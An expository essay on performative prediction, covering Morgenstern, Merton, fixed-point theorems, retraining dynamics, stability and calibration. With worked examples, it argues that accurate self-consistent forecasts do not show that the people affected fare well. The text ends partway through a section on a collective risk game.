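# Why self-consistent predictions are not evidence of alignment

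## What does it mean for a prediction to agree with the world it helps create?

A performative prediction changes the outcomes or data that people later judge it against. Forecasts of elections, prices and traffic are often performative, and so are many outputs of machine-learning systems. For example, a credit score affects the interest rate a borrower pays, and a recommendation affects which video a viewer watches. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is not performative, because it doesn't affect whether it rains. The distinction matters for AI alignment because people usually take accuracy as the sign that a predictive system works, and a system that helps produce the outcomes it predicts can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with understanding the world or serving people.

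Suppose a newspaper forecasts, a week before an election, that one candidate will get 60% of the vote. If the paper had not published the forecast, she would have got 54%. But some undecided voters like to back a winner, and she gets exactly 60%. The match does not show that 60% of voters favoured her before the paper came out, and someone who knows only the forecast and the result cannot tell whether the forecast influenced the vote.

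Voters can also shift toward the trailing party. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute this underdog effect to a concern for fairness, and the bandwagon effect, in which votes shift to the leading party, to mental shortcuts. A forecast is self-fulfilling when announcing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating when announcing it makes that outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of each from digital platforms. A service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. A service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and fills it up. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, add examples from banking and medicine. A bank that predicts a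 borrower will default raises the interest rate, which can cause the default. A hospital that predicts a patient will be readmitted provides follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

### From Morgenstern to the theorem of 1954

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. People would react to any forecast published with enough authority, and their reactions would change the outcome. If the forecaster adjusted the forecast to allow for those reactions, people would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes on a train, deciding whether to ride to Dover or get off early, while Moriarty tries to predict his choice and Holmes tries to predict Moriarty's prediction.

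Morgenstern was mainly concerned with self-negating forecasts. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes an invented bank in 1932, solvent and well run, that fails within days because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. He points out that the rumour becomes part of the bank's situation, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His definition is narrower than the modern one because it requires the belief to start out false and become true through the behaviour it provokes. A performative prediction need only have some influence, whether or not it was true at the start. Merton discussed self-negating cases, which he called "suicidal" prophecies, only in a footnote. Other scholars kept rediscovering the idea under new names, and the handbook chapter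 *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among them.

Merton also saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces evidence that seems to support it. The prophet, he wrote, will cite events "as proof that he was right from the very beginning". His main example was the American trade unionist who wanted to keep Black workers out of the union because he believed they were strikebreakers. There was some truth in this, but exclusion from the unions and from most other jobs had left those workers little choice except to cross picket lines. In industries where unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking almost disappeared. It took a change of policy to expose the mistake, because no amount of further observation under the old policy would have revealed it.

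In 1954, Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, gave a formal answer to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it quiet, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, to show that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the announcement.

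For a single number, the proof needs only school calculus. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let g(p) be the frequency with which the event happens after that announcement. Both lie between 0 and 1, and g is continuous, so small changes in the announcement make small changes in the outcome. The gap g(p) − p equals g(0) at p = 0, which cannot be negative, and g(1) − 1 at p = 1, which cannot be positive. Because the gap is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between these endpoints or at one of them, and there g(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point, meaning that once the forecaster announces it, the event happens with the announced probability. Geometrically, the graph of g runs unbroken from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where g(p) = p.

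Suppose g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the forecaster announces zero, the event happens 20% of the time, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the announcement raises the true frequency by five points. Setting 0.2 + 0.5p equal to p gives p = 0.4, so if the forecaster announces 40%, the event happens 40% of the time.

A forecaster who does not know g can still try to reach the self-consistent prediction by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one and deploying it. Here, that means announcing whatever frequency the last announcement led to. If the first announcement is 0.8, the event happens 60% of the time, so the next announcement is 0.6. The following announcements are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, with the distance from 0.4 halving each round.

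### What the theorem leaves open

Retraining finds the fixed point in this example, but the theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists, not that retraining will reach it. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as a claim about a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast until it matches the public's response. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. A small change to the example shows why the two claims differ. If g(p) = 1 − p, a strongly self-negating case, there is a fixed point at 0.5. But a forecaster who starts at 0.8 observes 0.2, announces 0.2, observes 0.8, and alternates between the two forever.

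A forecaster could instead calculate the fixed point in advance, but only by knowing g. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market this requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The fixed point is different if suppliers only half believe the forecast than if they fully believe it.

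There may also be several fixed points. Let p be the announced probability that a bank will fail, and suppose depositors respond so that the actual probability is g(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Then announcements of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true, so the same bank's chance of failing depends on what the forecaster announces. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and treats everyone in a bank run as a tracker. He finds that in such a group, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. So in situations like bank runs, a forecast that comes true is poor evidence even that the forecaster knew something. It is better evidence of this in traffic jams, where people avoid what they expect others to choose, because he finds that when a public forecast is correct there, a correct private one is also possible.

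The assumption of continuity matters too. Suppose drivers hear the announced chance of a jam on a bridge. If it is below 50%, they all set out and a jam is certain. If it is 50% or higher, enough of them stay home to prevent one. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so there is no fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, was more hopeful, maintaining that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct counterpart.

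A forecaster can get round the jump by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomised forecasts can pass a wide range of statistical checks however abruptly outcomes respond. But how well a forecast agrees with the world depends on how finely one checks. On the bridge, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 49% and 50%. Jams would then occur on about half of all days, close to the average forecast of 49.5%. But anyone who sorted the days by the exact forecast would find a jam on every 49% day and none on any 50% day.

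### From one forecast to a model

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020, calling it performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how the setting differs from the economists'. A central price forecast is one number for everybody, whereas a machine-learning model uses each person's features, such as age, income and medical history, to make a separate prediction for each, and these individual predictions change behaviour. People may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. The designer also picks the model from a limited family, which may contain no model that predicts perfectly even when nobody reacts.

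θ denotes the settings that single out one model in the family. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. It plays the role that g played for a single number. The basic version assumes that a model always leads to the same distribution of data, however long it has been deployed. Researchers have since relaxed this assumption.

A loss function measures the error of a prediction. For example, squared loss is (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of model θ on data drawn from the distribution D. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed, but here it depends on the deployed model, so we write it as D(θ). A model's performative risk is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its expected loss on the data that its deployment induces.

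A deployed model φ can therefore be the best available in two senses, which differ only in the data used to compare it with other models.

| Property of φ | What must hold for every alternative θ | Data used to score θ |
|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable | Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) | The data that φ induced |
| Performatively optimal | Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The data that θ would induce if deployed |

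Anyone with data gathered under the deployed model φ can test whether φ is stable by fitting the best model to those data and checking whether the new model does better on them. If it does not, retraining gives no reason to change φ. Optimality is much harder to certify, because the same data do not in general show how people would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

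Even in the example with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the stable announcement is not the one with the lowest performative risk. The stable announcement is 0.4. Its average squared loss on the data it induces is 0.24, and any other number would score worse on those data. But the performative risk of announcing p is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster minimizing loss would therefore announce that the event never happens and be wrong one time in five, for a risk of 0.20. The low announcement makes the event rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. That optimum is not stable, because an announcement of 0.2 would do better on the data it induces, and retraining would move the announcement back towards 0.4.

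### Calibration, stability and welfare

Forecasters usually check whether predictions agree with the world by measuring calibration. A predictor is calibrated if the outcome is positive in a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p. When a predictor announces a single number under squared loss and can choose any number between 0 and 1, calibration and stability are the same condition, g(p) = p.

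The relation between stability and calibration is looser when the model uses individual features. Squared loss is smallest when the prediction for each kind of person equals the true frequency among people of that kind. If the designer can choose any model, a stable model must predict these frequencies in the world it has produced, so it is calibrated. But a calibrated model need not be stable. Suppose a model gives everyone a 40% chance, and the event then happens to 20% of one half of the population and 60% of the other. The model is calibrated because the event happens to 40% of people overall, but predicting 20% for the first half and 60% for the second would cut the average loss from 0.24 to 0.20, so the model is not stable. Under the same free choice of model, stability is equivalent to a stronger condition, calibration for each kind of person separately. Perdomo proves a version of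 this for limited families of models. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes the checks supplied by a whole class of models is also stable against that class.

Limiting the family can also leave a stable model miscalibrated. Suppose the forecaster in the running example can announce only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. Announcing 30% leads to a frequency of 35%. Since 30% is still the closest option, the forecaster has no reason to switch, so the announcement is stable even though it is five percentage points too low. Announcing 50% leads to a frequency of 45%, so it is also stable but five points too high.

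"Self-consistent" is the general word for a predictor whose predictions match the world that exists because someone deployed it, and calibration and stability are precise versions of that idea. (Research on language models also uses "self-consistency" for agreement among several answers sampled from a model, which is a separate topic.)

Welfare, W(θ), is how well the affected people fare in the world that deploying θ produces, by a stated standard that does not refer to prediction error. For a lending model, the standard might be how many borrowers are still solvent after two years. The standard excludes prediction error because counting accuracy as a benefit would settle by definition whether accurate predictions are good for people. The calculations with 0.2 + 0.5p are the same whether the event is a recovery or a bankruptcy. A designer can write a social goal into the loss function, as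 Perdomo notes, but a loss that measures only error contains no such goal. An aligned system, as the term is used here, reliably produces outcomes that are good for the people affected, by a standard they could endorse.

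## How does a learning system reach this agreement, and does it then predict well?

Retraining leads to a performatively stable model when predictions influence the data only weakly. When the influence is strong, retraining can cycle among models without settling, but a learner that keeps its old models and picks among them at random still reaches a form of stability, no matter how people respond. A stable predictor can still be inaccurate, with an error close to the largest of any predictor the designer could have deployed.

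### Weak influence

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave a condition for convergence in 2020. It combines three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the settings of two models differ by some distance, the data distributions they induce differ by at most ε times that distance.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, and the slope determines which way retraining moves the model.
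- γ, the curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point, so a small change in slope moves that point only a little. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex.

Suppose two forecasters deploy different models and each retrains once. Their data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much, which moves the best model by at most 1/γ times the change in slope. After one round, the distance between the two models is therefore at most ρ = εβ/γ times what it was. If ρ is below 1, models from any two starting points get closer every round, and retraining converges to a single stable model. In the example with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and squared loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 and the distance from 0.4 halved each round.

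Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these requirements is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the model influences outcomes only very weakly. Let a model be a number θ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ for some ε > 0, and let the loss be yθ. Zero is a stable model. But if the deployed θ is positive, y is positive too, and the model with the lowest loss on those data is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

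Retraining can also fail to settle when people respond abruptly to a prediction. On the bridge, where drivers change their plans once the announced chance of a jam reaches 50%, a forecaster who retrains on the latest batch of data alternates between announcing 0% and 100%. Abrupt responses are common because many institutions act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help, which causes a jump in the student's real chance of graduating.

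### Randomising over past models

The forecaster on the bridge does better by fitting each new model to all the data so far, a method called follow-the-leader. Under squared loss, it then announces the share of past days with a jam. If the first announcement is 0.8, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. Every second one of these is 1/2, and the others approach 1/2 from below. Farina and Perdomo explain the behaviour of follow-the-leader in terms of regret.

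A learner's regret after T rounds is the total loss of the models it deployed, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. If the learner deploys θ₁, …, θ_T and observes the data points z₁, …, z_T, then

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

where ℓ is the loss and both sums run over the T rounds. The comparison leaves out how people would have responded to the alternative model. An algorithm has no regret if Regret_T grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several standard algorithms guarantee this even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People who react to a deployed model are an opponent of this kind, though usually a less hostile one.

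Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns the uniform mixture of the models θ₁, …, θ_T that such an algorithm has deployed. Each prediction comes from one of these models, picked at random with equal probability. The theorem guarantees that the mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T for any distribution map, meaning that no alternative model has an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than this amount on the data that the mixture induces.

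The proof fixes an arbitrary alternative model θ* and compares two quantities in each round. The first, A_t, is the expected amount by which the loss of θ_t exceeds that of θ* on fresh data from D(θ_t). The second, B_t, is the same excess on the single data point z_t that the learner observed. The average of the A_t is θ*'s advantage over the mixture, which should be small if the mixture is stable. The definition of regret limits only the average of the B_t.

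A martingale argument connects the two. The algorithm makes no random choices, so the data from earlier rounds determine θ_t. Once θ_t is deployed, z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so the expected value of B_t, given the earlier rounds, is A_t. Each difference A_t − B_t therefore has an expected value of zero regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and so does the sum of the differences. In expectation, the average of the A_t equals the average of the B_t, which is at most Regret_T/T.

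The argument uses the distribution map only as the source of z_t, so it holds however strongly or abruptly people respond. For follow-the-leader with squared loss and numbers between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound is (1 + ln T)/T, which is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. They prove similar results for when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, and for when several learners, such as competing navigation apps, influence the same population.

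The result applies only to the mixture, not to the final model. On the bridge, half of the models forecast exactly a 50% chance of a jam, after which there is no jam, and the other half forecast slightly less, after which a jam is certain. So each model is badly wrong about the day it helps to produce. The mixture is stable because the pooled days look like tosses of a fair coin, for which no single forecast does better than 50%. Farina and Perdomo point out that the mixture is also close to the performative optimum here, since no single forecast on the bridge can have a squared error below 0.25.

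### The difficulty of finding one stable model

An institution may want to deploy a single model rather than choose one at random from several. A stable model exists if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data, the loss is convex, and the range of possible models is bounded. The proof relies on the same kind of fixed-point argument used by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can be very hard to find as soon as ρ exceeds 1.

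Their result uses a class of problems called PPAD. A problem in this class always has a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no fast way of finding it. The class includes finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees and finding Nash equilibria, in which no player of a game can gain by being the only one to change strategy. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

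Anagnostides and colleagues show how to disguise a general fixed-point problem as a retraining problem. Take any continuous map T that turns one model into another, and suppose that deploying model x produces the data point

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small positive number. With squared loss and no other influence on the data, retraining replaces x with g(x). So x is stable exactly when g(x) = x, which happens exactly when T(x) = x. Whoever finds the stable model has also solved the original problem. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then ρ is at most 1 + λL, which can be as close to 1 as one likes. The disguise does demand more precision, because g(x) differs from x by only λ times the difference between T(x) and x. The problem remains PPAD-hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

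This result is about the worst case, so it does not show that stable credit-scoring models, for example, are hard to find. When the model is a single number, repeatedly halving the interval finds a crossing quickly, so the difficulty arises only with many parameters.

Randomising also takes many deployments, because each round needs a new one. The bound of (1 + ln T)/T falls to 0.01 only after about 760 rounds, while a large platform may be able to deploy a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer. For a convex loss and a model with d parameters, it finds a mixture that is stable to within a tolerance τ after roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments. The paper also shows that when ρ is at most 1 and the 2020 assumptions about the loss hold, the average of the models in such a mixture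 is itself a stable model, so the randomness is no longer needed. When ρ is above 1, there may be no efficient way to find a single stable model.

### Passing the tests with the worst forecast

Stability doesn't determine how large a predictor's errors are. Perdomo shows that even a predictor that passes very demanding checks can have errors about as large as possible.

In his framework, a test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. A predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If c always equals 1, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. If c equals 1 for smokers over sixty whose forecast is near 30% and 0 for everyone else, the test makes the same comparison within that group.

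Perdomo finds predictors that pass many such tests by using an existing algorithm called K29. For each forecast it might make, K29 adds up its past errors, y − p, giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low. The algorithm searches for a forecast at which the total is zero, and chooses 0 or 1 if there isn't one. The next outcome then cannot push the total further in the direction it already leans. Picking at random among the prediction rules from past rounds gives a predictor that passes the tests, with a discrepancy that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. K29 only corrects for its past errors, and uses no information about why the event happens or how people respond to forecasts.

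To show how little this can achieve, Perdomo constructs a world with no individual features in which the event happens with frequency

- g(p) = p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5,
- g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast matches the frequency, which is always one percentage point away from it. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces either 0.5 or a number just above it, 0.5 + α. The forecast is one point too low in the first case and one point too high in the second. The average of c(p)·(y − p) is then 0.005 times the difference between c(0.5) and c(0.5 + α). This difference goes to zero as α shrinks, for any given test c that is bounded and continuous in p. The test has to be continuous because sorting the cases by exact forecast would reveal the error, as it did on the bridge.

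The mixture always forecasts about 50% and the event happens about half the time, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and its squared error is almost exactly 0.25. A forecaster who always announces 0 has a squared error of 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time. Always announcing 1 gives the same error, because the event then happens 99% of the time. The worst single forecasts in this world, 0.49 and 0.51, have an error of 0.2501. The mixture passes the tests even though its error is within 0.0001 of that maximum and 25 times that of the best forecast.

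Ordinary retraining moves towards the bad forecasts even if it starts from a good one. A forecaster who begins by announcing 0 observes a frequency of 0.01 and announces that next. The frequency then rises to 0.02, and the pattern continues until the forecast reaches 0.5 after 50 rounds and begins to alternate between 0.5 and 0.51. On the data observed in each round, the new forecast has a squared error 0.0001 lower than the previous one. Yet over the 50 rounds, the forecaster's actual squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

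Squared error also gives equally good scores to announcing 0 and announcing 1, although the event almost never happens after an announcement of 0 and almost always happens after an announcement of 1.

### Retraining to the highest risk

Perdomo's world contains a jump, but such failures can also occur when the response is smooth and fairly weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges, as the 2020 theorem guarantees, to the model with the highest performative risk.

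For example, let the model be a number θ between −10 and 10, let deploying it produce the data point z = 0.8θ (so ρ is 0.8), and let the loss be θ²/2 − θz. Suppose θ starts at 10, so that z is 8 and the loss is −30 (lower is better). The best model on those data is 8, with a loss of −32. Deploying it lowers z to 6.4 and raises the loss to −19.2. The next model is 6.4, and the sequence continues towards 0. Each update lowers the loss on the existing data but raises it once the new model is in use. The performative risk of θ is −0.3θ², so the stable model, 0, has the highest risk of any model in the range. The same thing happens in examples of this form whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1, and widening the range of θ can make the gap between the stable and the optimal model arbitrarily large.

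It is less clear how much this example shows about prediction. The loss can be rewritten as (θ − z)²/2 − z²/2. The first term is squared error, and the second lowers the loss when z is far from 0. Retraining does not optimize the second term because, on a fixed set of data, it is the same for every candidate model. The stable model has zero squared error, since it predicts 0 and z is 0. The example therefore shows that retraining does not optimize any goal that depends only on the data, even one written into the loss. The evidence that a stable forecast can also be inaccurate comes from Perdomo's construction, where the loss is plain squared error.

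### How far stable models are from optimal ones

When influence is weak enough, stable models cannot be far from optimal ones. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex, the distance between any stable model and any performatively optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. In the example with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, L is 1, ε is 0.5 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.5. The actual distance is 0.4, between a stable forecast of 0.4 and an optimal one of 0. If the influence were a tenth as strong, with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.05p, the bound would be 0.05. The stable forecast would be about 0.211 and the optimal one about 0.194, a gap that few forecasters would worry about.

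The bound doesn't help in the problematic cases. Miller and colleagues point out that, in their example, L grows with the range of models. With the numbers above, the bound guarantees that the stable model is within 16 of the optimum, but every model is within 10 of it. Perdomo's world has a jump at 0.5, so no finite ε describes it and the theorem doesn't apply.

The reply therefore depends on how strong performative effects usually are. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo call the 2020 restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", citing studies of education and online search. If they are right, the bound is reassuring mainly for systems whose predictions hardly affect the people they describe.

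A designer could aim for the performative optimum directly. Miller and colleagues show that, under an extra condition on how the data respond, performative risk is convex when ρ is at most 1/2, which makes its minimum much easier to find. The running example, with ρ equal to 1/2, is at that limit, and its risk of 0.2 + 0.1p is a straight line. But the search requires either trying many models or first estimating how people respond. Farina and Perdomo leave open which natural conditions on the distribution map would make stable models optimal as well.

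### Recovering a stable signal

A more recent defence of retraining accepts that influence can be strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have some component that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls a stable signal. For a video platform that predicts how long people will watch, the signal might be the quality of the video. Predictions also affect watch time, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. In the simplest version, the average outcome for an item x when the platform deploys predictor f is

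s(x) + βf(x),

where s(x) is the signal and β is now the strength of the feedback, rather than the smoothness of the loss.

If β is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles on a finite prediction. With β = 3, for example, predictions roughly triple each round. Hardt's remedy is regularization, which here means adding a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction to the loss. Minimizing squared error plus this penalty gives the update

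new f(x) = (s(x) + βf(x)) / (1 + δ).

The feedback is now divided by 1 + δ, so retraining converges to s(x)/(1 + δ − β) whenever β is between 0 and 1 + δ. With β = 3 and δ = 6, this is a quarter of the signal for every item. The predictions have the wrong scale, but they are proportional to the signal and rank the items correctly. This holds however weak the signal is compared with the feedback. It also holds if deployment changes how often each kind of item appears in the data, because the calculation is separate for each item.

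Anagnostides and colleagues caution that enough regularization to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's model, regularized predictions still reflect the signal but no longer match the average outcomes. When a prediction settles at a quarter of the signal, the average outcome is seven quarters of the signal, or seven times the prediction. Hardt shows how to calculate the unpenalized stable point from the penalized one if the strength of the feedback is known or can be worked out from successive rounds of retraining.

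The ranking guarantee also requires equally strong feedback for every item. When the strength varies, the stable prediction without a penalty is s(x)/(1 − β(x)), which Hardt notes need not point in the direction of the signal. In a hypothetical example, video A has the stronger signal, but watch time for video B responds more to promotion.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, s | 4 | 3 |
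| Feedback, β | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stable prediction without a penalty | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Resulting watch time | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Settled prediction with δ = 1 | 2.22 | 2.14 |
| Resulting watch time | 4.44 | 4.29 |

Without a penalty, both predictions are exactly right, but the order of the videos is reversed. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the original order. A smaller penalty might not be enough. At δ = 0.5, the predictions are 3.08 and 3.33, and video A ranks first only when δ is above 0.8. A large enough penalty would always restore the order of two unequal signals, but the size needed depends on feedback strengths that the platform may not know.

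Prediction error gives the platform no reason to add the penalty. With δ = 1, each prediction is half the watch time that follows, so anyone comparing the two would conclude that the model was badly miscalibrated. Removing the penalty and retraining would correct the error and put video B back on top.

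## Can the predictions be right while people do badly?

A predictor can be exactly right about a world in which people do badly, because stability and calibration concern only the match between predictions and outcomes. The argument has four steps:

1. A deployed model φ is stable if Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) for every alternative θ. Both sides use the data that φ induced, so the condition compares many models on one world.
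2. Whether people would do better under θ depends on the world that θ would produce. Finding out means comparing W(φ) with W(θ), and D(θ) does not appear in the stability condition.
3. Suppose two models are both stable and people do better under one of them. Now reverse the welfare standard, replacing W with −W, so that the better world counts as the worse one. Both models are still stable, because W does not appear in the condition either.
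4. Stability therefore cannot rank the two worlds.

A designer cannot fix this by adding welfare to the loss and retraining, because retraining ignores any part of the loss that depends only on the data, as in the example from Miller and colleagues. Welfare depends only on the data because, as Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, predictions affect it only by changing what people do.

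Performative optimality compares the worlds that different models would bring about, but only by each model's loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that "operate well on the distribution that the models themselves are inducing". When the loss measures only prediction error, a model does best where people are easiest to predict, whether or not they are well off.

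### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose that during a drought, a water company announces the chance that a household will cut its water use. If the forecast is 50% or more, households think the effort is worthwhile and 90% of them save water. If it is lower, only 10% do. The reservoir lasts the summer when 90% save, and runs dry when 10% do.

Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 both come true, so both are calibrated and stable. This doesn't depend on using squared error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that under a strictly proper score, a forecast is a fixed point exactly when it is performatively stable. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize its expected value only by giving the true probability.

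When the forecast is p and the true frequency is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero for both forecasts, so each has an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Any other forecast leads to one of the same two frequencies but does not match it, so its error is higher. Both forecasts are therefore also performatively optimal. A company that tried every possible forecast and chose by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to a full reservoir over the one that leads to an empty reservoir.

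Suppose that a high forecast leads 85% of households to save, instead of 90%. The reservoir still lasts the summer. The best forecast in that world is 0.85, with an error of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, while the error in the dry world is still 0.09. The dry world's forecast is more accurate because people there behave more alike. If 95% saved, the error would be 0.0475 and the forecast for the full reservoir would be more accurate, again because people there behave more alike, which is irrelevant to whether they are better off.

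Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, learning and steering. Learning is a model's error on current data. Steering is the change in that error when deploying the model changes the data. If the company currently announces 0.85, a forecast of 0.1 has an error of 0.69 on current data. But announcing 0.1 makes most households stop saving, which lowers the forecast's error by 0.60, to 0.09. A company that minimizes performative risk would therefore switch to 0.1, while one that only retrains never would, because 0.1 has a large error on its current data.

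Retraining has a different weakness, which is that its final forecast depends on its starting one. A company that starts at 0.50 observes 90% saving, announces 0.9 and stays there. If it starts at 0.49, it observes 10% saving, announces 0.1 and stays there. If it randomises, announcing 0.9 on some days and 0.1 on the others, its average error is 0.09, and no single forecast does better on the pooled data. Every such mixture is stable, so average saving can settle anywhere between 10% and 90%.

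Making forecasts accurate can also widen the gap between groups when a model uses individual features. In an example adapted from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, half of a school's pupils belong to group A and half to group B. If the school forecasts a 50% chance of graduating for everyone, 60% of A and 40% of B graduate. Each ten-point change in a group's forecast moves its graduation rate three points in the same direction.

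| Forecasts for A and B | Graduation rates | Gap, in points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.250 |
| 64.3% and 35.7% (stable) | 64.3% and 35.7% | 28.6 | 0.230 |
| 75% and 25% (performatively optimal) | 67.5% and 32.5% | 35 | 0.225 |

Half of all pupils graduate in every row, so the three worlds are equally good if we only count graduates. But if we value equal chances, the more accurate the predictions are, the worse the world is.

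A system that pursues one social objective can still settle on a point that is poor by another. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) illustrates this with a navigation service whose routing strategy varies along a scale. A toy social cost, which combines the average and the variability of travel time, is lowest at about 0.3 on the scale. The paper calls this point performatively stable and warns that it can lock a city into a configuration that is worse by other objectives. If the cost curve scores each strategy on the traffic that strategy causes, the lowest point is a performative optimum rather than a stable point, but the warning applies to either.

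### Prediction in a collective risk game

The drought example assumes how residents respond to a forecast. Góis and colleagues instead derive people's responses from their incentives, in a game that economists use to study problems such as climate change.

Each player starts with an endowment B and either cooperates, at a cost of cB, or defects. If the share of cooperators in the group reaches a threshold T, everyone's endowment is safe. If it does not, a disaster wipes out the endowments with probability r. The researchers' simulations use B = 1, c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, which gives these expected payoffs:

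| | Threshold reached | Threshold missed |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cooperator | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A player saves 0.2 by defecting unless the group needs her cooperation to reach the threshold, in which case cooperating raises her payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. A rational player therefore cooperates only if she thinks the probability that she is pivotal, meaning that the group is exactly one cooperator short without her, exceeds c/r, which here is one half. A single group has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody cooperates and one in which exactly as many people cooperate as the threshold requires.

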